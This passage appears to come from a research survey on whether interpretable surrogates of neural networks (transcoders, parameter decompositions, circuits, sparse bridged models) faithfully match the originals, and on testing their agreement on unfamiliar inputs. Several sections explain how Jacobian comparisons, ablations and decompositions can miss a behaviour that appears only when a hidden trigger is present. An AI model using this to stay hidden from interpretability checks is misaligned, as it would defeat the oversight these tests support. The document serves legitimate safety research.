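Olah therefore added a penalty like the one Wu and colleagues had tried in distillation, the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which is 6 in this example. Calculating complete Jacobians takes a lot of computation in a large network, so Olah multiplied their difference by a random vector v and used the squared length of the result. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared length in this example is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six, so the average is again 6.

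The penalty removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this as a preliminary result and names two problems. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty by using barely active features with steep slopes, which change its Jacobian but have little other effect. Matching the original's Jacobian perfectly might also be undesirable, because if the original spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian contains small effects that a readable surrogate should leave out.

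### How well real transcoders match

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian standard to transcoders for existing language models. They compared Jacobians by cosine similarity, treating each one as a long list of numbers. Identical Jacobians score 1, and the two in Olah's example would score 0.58. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder scored about 0.3.

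Nearly all of this similarity came from features that copied single neurons of the original, with input and output weights that closely matched those of the neurons. Those features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders with a different random seed, most of the features that reappeared were also copies of neurons. Many of the remaining features may therefore reflect the transcoder's training more than how the original works.

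Their comparison with neurons also shows that predicting an MLP's output more closely does not always make the whole model behave more like the original. They built a surrogate by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a simple linear correction. It reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet its final predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's.

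*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an original whose internal parts are known. The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01, but the vectors its features added to the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees.

A low Jacobian score does not prove that a transcoder will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only responses to very small changes and did not test how the transcoders behaved under interventions. The ideal score may also be below 1, given Olah's point about neurons that represent several concepts.

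### Several steps turned into one

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the original model's internal state after every layer. Olah notes that this limits how far its method can differ from the original's, much as two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output.

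*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a logical task whose true circuit is known. It shows that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of single steps while still matching the original network's behavior.

A small network shows how this can happen. Let a, b, c and d each be 1 or −1. The network should output 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. Its first layer computes

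e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

and its second layer computes max(0, e + f + g + h − 1). If a differs from b, either e or f is 1, and if c differs from d, either g or h is 1. The output is 1 only when both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder can skip the intermediate step. The feature

max(0, a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and is 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four features of this kind cover every case in which the answer should be 1, and they can write that answer straight to the second layer's output. Other features can still reproduce e, f, g and h, so every layer's output matches on all 16 inputs.

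The two models differ outside those 16 inputs. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0. They also respond differently to an internal intervention. If a tester sets e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer, the original always outputs 0, while the surrogate still gives the correct answer.

The usual sparsity penalty can encourage this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature with activation a costs

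λ · tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a)

where w combines everything the feature writes to all layers, and λ and c are constants. Suppose c and a are both 1. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has ‖w‖ = 2 and costs 0.96λ. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, cost 3.05λ in total.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The 2026 paper reports that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behavior. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen an example in a prompt about countries and their capitals. Ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another, whereas the cross-layer transcoder moved all of them to the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it hides the fact that features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each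 other in the longer one. Nobody knows the true circuit, so either explanation could be misleading.

### Components that add up to the original's weights

Parameter decomposition avoids training a substitute with a different structure. It divides the original's weights into components that must add up to those weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

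W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each learned component uvᵀ has rank 1, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. Unlike a singular value decomposition, the sum can contain more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

With every component switched on, the surrogate is identical to the original network, so the weight distance is zero and the outputs match on every input. But it is no easier to understand than the original. People instead examine the few components that matter for a particular input, and these could still mislead them about how the network works.

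Bushnaq and colleagues show that components can add up to the network's weights and still only memorize the training inputs. There could be one component for each training input, which gives the right answer for that input by itself, plus a final component that makes the total correct. If the original network computes f(x) = 2x and has two training inputs, the components could be 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2. Either of the first two gives the right answer alone, but switching on both gives 4x. These components are a memorized list, like the extra feature in Olah's example.

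Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a stricter requirement. For each input, a second network marks which components are important. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses some random ones and searches for others that change the output most.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position. The table shows how well different versions predicted text. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

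| Version | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components except the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important components and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important components only | 2.94 | 12% |

The readable version therefore loses much of the original's ability. A search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components exposed a larger weakness. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of these combinations change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but doubt that it should be complete, because a search can also exploit random noise in parts that barely contribute. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

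One of their examples shows why the stricter test is useful. After the text "< u , v", the original network gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing certain attention components lowered this to 1.5%. In a simplified circuit for the same prediction, removing the same components seemed to make no difference, as the probability stayed near 100%. It fell to 2.1% only when the researchers also switched on unimportant components in a damaging combination.

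Parameter decomposition has some advantages over transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, the number in use grew almost in proportion, because broad features split into narrower ones. In parameter decomposition, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose eightfold. Parameter decomposition also reproduced the original network's predictions better for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained toward the same goal, although parameter decomposition did better on tests that differed from its training.

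### Weights or Jacobians

Requiring the parts to sum to the original weights still allows many decompositions. For example, the matrix [3, 1; 1, 3] is the sum of [2, 2; 2, 2] and [1, −1; −1, 1], but also of [3, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 3]. All four parts have rank 1, and the weights alone do not show which pair describes how the network works.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the network's internal activity to narrow the choice. Their method ties each component to an activation feature and trains the active components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix. For one matrix of Qwen3-8B, an AI judge tried to pick out an unrelated example from a set of examples that activated a component. It succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for Bushnaq and colleagues' method and 20% for guessing. This test measures how readable the components are, not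 how faithful they are. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that components add up to the original's weights, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

Olah's objection to relying on weights is that reordering or rescaling nodes changes the weights but not the output. Olah therefore prefers the Jacobian. In a layer with ReLU, it is

J(x) = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ, summed over the nodes active on x

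where aᵢ and bᵢ are a node's incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering the nodes leaves the sum unchanged. So does rescaling, because any factor applied to aᵢ cancels in bᵢ. The Jacobian also shows which nodes are active together on a given input, which the weights alone do not.

The objection is weaker against parameter decomposition, which works with a single fixed set of weights. If someone rescales a ReLU node, they can rescale the components in the same way without changing the explanation.

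Comparing Jacobians can miss a behavior that depends on a trigger. Suppose one node computes max(0, x − 10), and x exceeds 10 only when the trigger is present. On inputs without the trigger, the node's output and slope are both zero. A transcoder that lacks the node can therefore match the original's outputs and Jacobians perfectly on those inputs and still fail to reproduce the behavior when the trigger appears.

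Components that add up to the original's weights must include this node's weights somewhere, so running all of them would still produce the behavior. But training on familiar inputs gives no reason to mark those components as important, so someone reading only the important ones would miss the node. To find it, a tester would also have to examine the unused components and the remainder Δ, or already have an input that contains the trigger.

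## Experiments that intervene inside the network

The human-readable parts of a simplified network help predict the original's behavior only if the original has parts that do the same job. Researchers check this by changing a value inside a running network and seeing what happens to the output. Watching the network is not enough, because Li and colleagues found attention heads that predicted a network's rule without producing the behavior.

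### Ablation, patching and interchange

Ablation disables part of a network by overwriting its activation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activation over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the part's activation on a different input. Suppose a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on a similar sentence with other names, then copies one part's activation from that run into the original run. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the part carried information about the names.

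To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its parts running and ablate everything else:

F(x) = M(x with a set to ã, for every activation a outside the circuit)

Here M is the full network and ã is the replacement value. The circuit F then acts as a surrogate for M on one task.

An interchange intervention patches the original and the surrogate in matching places and compares their outputs. Suppose two models both output a + b + c, where each input is 0 or 1. The surrogate first computes V = a + b and then adds c, while the original first computes H = b + c and then adds a. A tester who wrongly assumes that V corresponds to H runs both models on (0, 0, 0), but overwrites V and H with their values for (1, 1, 0). The surrogate outputs 2 + 0 = 2, and the original outputs 0 + 1 = 1. Of the 64 ordered pairs of inputs, 24 give matching outputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 37.5%.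 If the original also computed a + b first, the accuracy would be 100%.

The order of the steps makes no difference as long as both models add correctly. But if neither could store an intermediate result above 10, they would still agree when every input is at most 5, but not on 1, 6 and 8. The surrogate would output 7 + 8 = 15, while the original would reduce 6 + 8 to 10 and output 11. An interchange intervention could have revealed the different order of steps using only small numbers, which is why interventional agreement might predict behavior after a shift.

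Causal abstraction is the general claim that a surrogate's parts correspond to the original's. It requires a map τ that translates the original's internal states into values for the surrogate's variables. Intervening on the original and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the surrogate in the matching way. In practice, researchers usually test only values that arise on actual inputs and compare only the final outputs.

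### Every subcircuit of an XOR network

In a small enough network, a researcher can list every possible circuit and compare them all. "Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of posts by an author writing as unruly abstractions, does this for networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A subcircuit is a choice of which nodes and connections to keep. Many subcircuits gave the right answer on all four input combinations, so the author first compared sets of nodes, keeping as many connections as possible in each.

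Two sets, numbered 34 and 44, ranked highest. Adding noise to the inputs made every subcircuit sometimes disagree with the full network, but did not clearly separate these two. Inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1, did not clearly separate them either.

This network had been trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the output tests did separate the best candidates but gave conflicting rankings. Set 44 handled noise better, while set 47 did better on inputs far outside the usual range.

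The author then returned to the first network and changed the activations of individual nodes:

- When the node belonged to the subcircuit and the new value was in its normal range, set 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than set 44.
- When the new value was extreme, most subcircuits passed, probably because the activation function flattens out and hides differences.
- When the node lay outside the subcircuit, a normal value had little effect, but an extreme one made every subcircuit fail to match the network.

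Averaged over these tests, set 34 was ahead, but not by enough to convince the author. The last round of tests was counterfactual and asked what the output would have been if only part of the network had received a different input. One run, called clean, produces the behavior of interest, and a corrupted run on another input does not. The author copied activations from one run to the other in four ways:

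| Test | Activations copied | Expected if the subcircuit explains the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The subcircuit's, from clean to corrupted | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | The subcircuit's, from corrupted to clean | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | All others, from clean to corrupted | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | All others, from corrupted to clean | The clean output remains |

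Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only set 34 had the highest scores for both completeness and independence. The candidates therefore differed mainly in the influence of the nodes they left out. But set 34 has several versions with different connections, and they all scored the same.

Internal tests can therefore distinguish circuits that output tests cannot. The experiment doesn't show whether they identify the better predictor, because sets 34 and 44 had behaved about equally well on unfamiliar inputs. Because a subcircuit is part of the original network, the tester also knows which nodes correspond. With most surrogates, such as distilled students, the tester doesn't know this.

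### Scores that depend on the ablation

For larger networks, results depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the correct name:

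score = 100% × (circuit's score for the correct name − its score for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means that it assigns a higher probability to the wrong name. Wang and others, who discovered the circuit, reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods gave scores below 0% or above 100%.

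The score depended on how the ablation was done. Ablating connections instead of whole nodes raised it substantially, because ablating a node affects every part that receives its output, while ablating a connection affects only one. Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word also gave lower scores than sparing the words where the circuit is supposed to work.

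The score also depended on whether preferences were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the correct name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that matches its model on average may therefore poorly predict the model's behavior on the one input that a safety tester cares about.

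Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny Transformer whose weights come directly from a written program, so the true circuit is known. The network computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every input, so patching in another input's activation changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positions, which makes the connection essential. Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once "correct" was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

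For the same reason, a circuit found by patching or mean ablation can leave out a node that responds only to a trigger. The set of important components in parameter decomposition can have the same omission.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations of a network can pass the same test, even when the method is fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies: finding a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior, then working out what it computes; and starting with a candidate algorithm, then searching the network for places where its variables could be stored. In a single XOR network, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and 159 perfect mappings between an algorithm and the network.

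This happens partly because networks can be redundant. Suppose two nodes both compute the right answer on familiar inputs, and the network outputs 1 if either node is active. Each node alone is then a circuit that matches the network on those inputs. If one of them also responds to a trigger, a circuit containing only the other node will match the network until the trigger appears.

The problem also occurs beyond toy networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that changing the settings of a circuit search in GPT-2 small yields many different circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports similar instability in Transformers that predict the next step of a proof. Different circuits shared few exact connections, and under some definitions of a circuit the overlap was no better than chance. The set of attention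 heads was more stable, so a coarse description of a circuit may be more trustworthy than a detailed one.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many nodes. Researchers therefore often look for an alignment map φ that rearranges a layer's activations h so that each variable has its own block of numbers. To intervene, they replace one block and convert the result back:

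h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one block replaced by the same block of φ(hₛ))

where hₛ is the layer's activations on a second input. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their theorem has these assumptions:

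- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activations in every layer lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.

If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After the replacement, it can convert the result into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the tester attributes to the network. The adder shows why the second assumption matters. If a layer stores only a and b + c, the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same activations, so no map could recover a + b.

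Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

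Testers can use this as a control. If the same kind of map scores equally well on an untrained network, the score is weak evidence about the trained one. Restricting maps to linear ones also helps, but some networks may not store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can still lead to disagreements. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that a patch can have the expected effect by activating a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion. A toy network that copies its input x has three hidden nodes:

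h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run on 5, spreading the change equally over both nodes. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so each node increases by 2, giving h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the network carried x to the output through h₁ + h₂. But h₃ is still 1, and no input can make h₂ equal 2.

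*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the proposed test for illusions also rejects correct explanations. The test removes the part of a patch that the output weights ignore and checks how much of the effect remains. Applied to h₃, the node that carries the signal, the test reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so only 20% of the change remains. For the misleading patch, 40% remains.

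The reply adds that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining direction to length one, and says this makes the apparent illusion larger. But in this example, rescaling removes the apparent illusion, because both patches then keep their full effect. With or without rescaling, the test does not distinguish the misleading patch from the other one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider such effects facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues looked for the variable that records the order of the names, interchange intervention accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Wu, Geiger and colleagues take this to mean that the variable was not found at all.

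The reply weakens the test but not the warning. Someone who wants to predict behavior needs to know how the network works in states that inputs can produce, and the toy patch creates a state that no input can produce. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that a patched location is the right one, but they do not reject patching.

Such disputes are hard to settle when every group uses its own tasks and scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and others released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks and models. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections a task requires, and the other tests how well they find a variable from a readable causal model. On the second track, methods that learn a linear map from matched interventions worked best. However, a method could do well on these tasks and still produce a surrogate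 that fails on a new kind of input.

### Sparse models linked to dense ones

Another approach is to train a readable model alongside the original and connect the two. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each node had few connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

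Gao and colleagues trained bridges to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one part of the bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training also runs hybrids that use one model's earlier layers and the other's later layers, and penalizes any KL divergence between their outputs and the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to match the dense one at every stage, not just in its final output.

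The bridges make it possible to test whether an edit in the readable model carries over to the original. Gao and colleagues tried two:

- One node in the sparse model indicated whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the node as if the string were single-quoted, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.
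- Another node indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The models received a line ending in "return True", which needs no colon, and the researchers set the node as if the line began with "while". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These edits are direct evidence of interventional agreement between two separate networks, evidence that few surrogates have. But Gao and colleagues picked both nodes by hand, used models with only four layers, and call the results preliminary. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect this method to explain a leading model completely. They suggest training a linked sparse model on a narrow range of inputs instead, such as those that involve deception or refusal.

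Without a bridge, a sparse model may work differently from the dense one it came from. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2's attention sparse. The resulting model's circuits overlapped with the original's by only about 40% to 50%. The paper does not treat this as a failure, because its aim is a simpler model that works equally well, but the difference matters to someone who wants to understand the original.

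The circuits that researchers extract from a sparse model can also misrepresent that model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. An automatic search found the circuits by removing nodes while keeping task performance high. One task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".

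Drori then changed the task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, that did this with over 95% accuracy. Nothing in training should have taught the model this nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

Circuits for the real tasks had related faults. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it focused on the name. In another, a node detected the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation at the end of the sentence did not depend on that name. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but suggests that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

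### Internal tests and behavior after a shift

Few of these experiments tested new kinds of input. None scored a range of surrogates by interchange interventions and then checked whether the scores predicted which ones would still match the original after the inputs changed. Some results come close, but they support different conclusions.

The most encouraging experiment involves a prediction that Gao and colleagues made from a circuit in their sparse model. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the model answers correctly. In a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only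 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket.

The full sparse model made this mistake on long lists. As the circuit predicted, it also closed a simple list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a readable circuit had revealed a failure in other models before anyone tested them for it. But the researchers did not say that bridges linked these dense models to the sparse one, so the models may share the weakness because they solve the same task in similar ways. The researchers also did not count how many such predictions would succeed.

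Drori's results are less encouraging. In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

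The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 circuits performed well enough on the original sentences. Many of them followed only the second rule and almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched, so they would agree with the full model on only about 19% of the same-gender sentences. A circuit that performed well with everything else ablated could still behave differently from the model after a small change to the sentences.

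Interventional agreement may also disappear on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange intervention accuracy was low. By contrast, Wu, Geiger and colleagues report that in their earlier study of the language model Alpaca, accuracy stayed around 85% on inputs from outside the training domain. That study used linear maps, which may explain part of the difference, although the models and tasks differed too.

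Drori's 77 circuits would suit the missing experiment. A tester could take a sentence about Leo and Mia and replace the activations at the first name with those from a sentence about Rita and Alex. The network would then process two female names, a combination that never occurs in the original sentences. A circuit that uses the first name should switch from "him" to "her", while one that uses only the second name should still predict "him". If the full model switches, the tester could reject the circuit that uses only the second name without needing any same-gender sentences.

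Interchange interventions can combine activations from familiar inputs in new ways, which is an advantage over only comparing outputs on those inputs. But they cannot supply an activation that doesn't appear in any recorded run, such as one that only an unsuspected trigger produces.

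## Testing agreement on unfamiliar inputs

The result of a safety test based on off-distribution agreement depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses, and these may not include the dangerous ones. Testers can sample inputs from distribution shifts they have thought of, extrapolate from familiar inputs, or search for disagreements and try to prove that none exist.

### Fidelity at both ends of the income range

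Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a network that predicts California house prices had a fidelity of about 0.65 in both the middle-income group used for training and the top tenth by income, but only 0.289 in the bottom tenth. A tester who had chosen only high-income homes as the unfamiliar inputs would have concluded that the surrogate agreed with the network equally well when income changed.

The fidelity score is

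1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

so it depends on how much the network's own predictions vary within a group. Suppose the mean squared difference between the two models is 0.07 in both groups. If the variance of the network's predictions is 0.2 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the scores are 0.65 and 0.30. Eshbaugh attributes the low score to highly nonlinear behavior by the network among low-income homes, but a smaller spread of predictions could account for part of it.

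The surrogate's fidelity was much worse in the low-income group than in the middle group, but comparing the two models' accuracy would not have revealed this. The surrogate's typical error on actual prices exceeded the network's by only 0.128 in the low-income group, compared with 0.199 in the middle group.

Similarly, one of the simplified bracket networks matched its original on new structures but not on deeper nesting. The bound with M can extend a result from one shift to another only if no input is much more common under the second shift than under the first.

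### Agreement on the line

If agreement fell in a regular way between familiar and shifted inputs, a tester could measure it on the first and predict it on the second. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks' accuracy on shifted images often follows a line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows nearly the same line:

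Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on P) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.

Measuring agreement, unlike measuring accuracy, doesn't require correct labels, so a tester can find the slope a and intercept b from unlabeled shifted images and use them to predict accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar photographs has a probit value of 1.645, so its predicted probit value on the new ones is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to actual accuracies predicts 87.9%.

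A more precise version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Let A₁ and A₂ be two networks' accuracies on familiar inputs and G their agreement, with A₁′, A₂′ and G′ the same quantities on shifted inputs. Subtracting the agreement line from the average of the two accuracy lines removes b:

½[Φ⁻¹(A₁′) + Φ⁻¹(A₂′)] = Φ⁻¹(G′) + a · (½[Φ⁻¹(A₁) + Φ⁻¹(A₂)] − Φ⁻¹(G))

Every term on the right side of the equation can be measured without labels for the shifted inputs. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks are enough to solve for their three unknown accuracies.

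Baek and colleagues tested at least 150 networks on most shifts. The table gives the slope a and R² for both lines, and the more precise method's average error in percentage points.

| Shift | Accuracy line: a, R² | Agreement line: a, R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 0.842, 0.999 | 0.857, 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2, new photographs | 0.768, 0.999 | 0.839, 0.996 | 3.93 |
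| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834, 0.995 | 0.870, 0.996 | 1.45 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, 0.998 | 0.954, 0.995 | 1.30 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 0.373, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.226 | 5.47 |
| Wildlife camera images | 0.700, 0.738 | 0.411, 0.424 | 4.95 |

The method does worse on the tissue and wildlife images, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. A tester can spot this problem without labels by checking whether the agreement points are scattered.

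If both models can run on the shifted inputs, a tester can measure their agreement directly by counting matches, without the line. The line could help when the original takes a lot of compute to run. The tester would fit it using networks that need little compute, measure how often the surrogate and the original agree on familiar inputs, and use the line to predict their agreement on the shifted ones. In the CIFAR-10.1 example, 95% agreement on familiar photographs would give a prediction of 88.6% on the new ones.

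Whether this works depends on the surrogate. Baek and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single training run also followed the line, which suggests the method may work for earlier checkpoints. But the agreement and accuracy lines coincided only for neural networks. They differed for linear models, random forests and other simple models, so the method may not suit a readable surrogate of that kind.

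### Where the line fails

Fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained model can agree so often on shifted inputs that they look more robust than they are. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found this problem when the copies differed only in the order of their training examples or in which examples they saw. Their accuracy fell on shifted inputs, but they agreed almost as often as on familiar ones. When each copy started with a different random final layer, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. On corrupted photographs, the prediction error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37.0% with different example orders and 35.9% with different subsets of the data.

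This suggests a compressed or lightly fine-tuned copy may keep agreeing with its original more often than a line fitted to results from varied networks would predict. High agreement would then come from shared mistakes, which are useful in a safety test.

The method also worked on a mix of language model families. Fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models fell on the same line on question answering, and the prediction errors on four distribution shifts ranged from 1.6% to 6.3%. The method was unreliable for pre-trained models that had not been fine-tuned for the task.

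The estimate can be wrong even when the agreement line fits well. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), a theoretical analysis, finds that the two lines can have the same slope but different intercepts. An error of 0.1 in the intercept b would lower the 88.6% in the example to 86.5%.

Some shifts reverse the usual positive relationship between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on shifted ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on colored digits and satellite images. Many of the labels were wrong, and incidental cues in the images became less reliable after the shift. Networks that scored higher on familiar inputs scored lower on shifted ones. In the satellite data, the positive relationship remained when training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong labels.

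Even an accurate prediction is only an overall agreement score, so it does not show whether the surrogate shares the original's rare misbehavior.

### Searching for disagreement

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, built a tool called DFLARE that applies this idea to a network and its compressed copy, using only the models' outputs. It starts with an image that both models classify the same way and edits it repeatedly. Edits score higher if they push the two models' output probabilities further apart or produce a combination of outputs not seen before, and the tool favors kinds of edit that are likely to raise the score.

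Ordinary test data can miss differences between a compressed network and its original. Three quantized networks from earlier work disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of test images. But across 21 pairs of networks, including pruned copies and distilled students, the testing tool DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image. It took an average of 0.52 seconds and 25 queries, compared with more than 52 seconds and about 3,600 queries for an earlier tool, DiffChaser.

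These results show that disagreements lie close to ordinary images, but not how often users would encounter them, because the edited images may look unlike anything a camera produces. The search also relies on gradual increases in the score, so it gets no guidance toward a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

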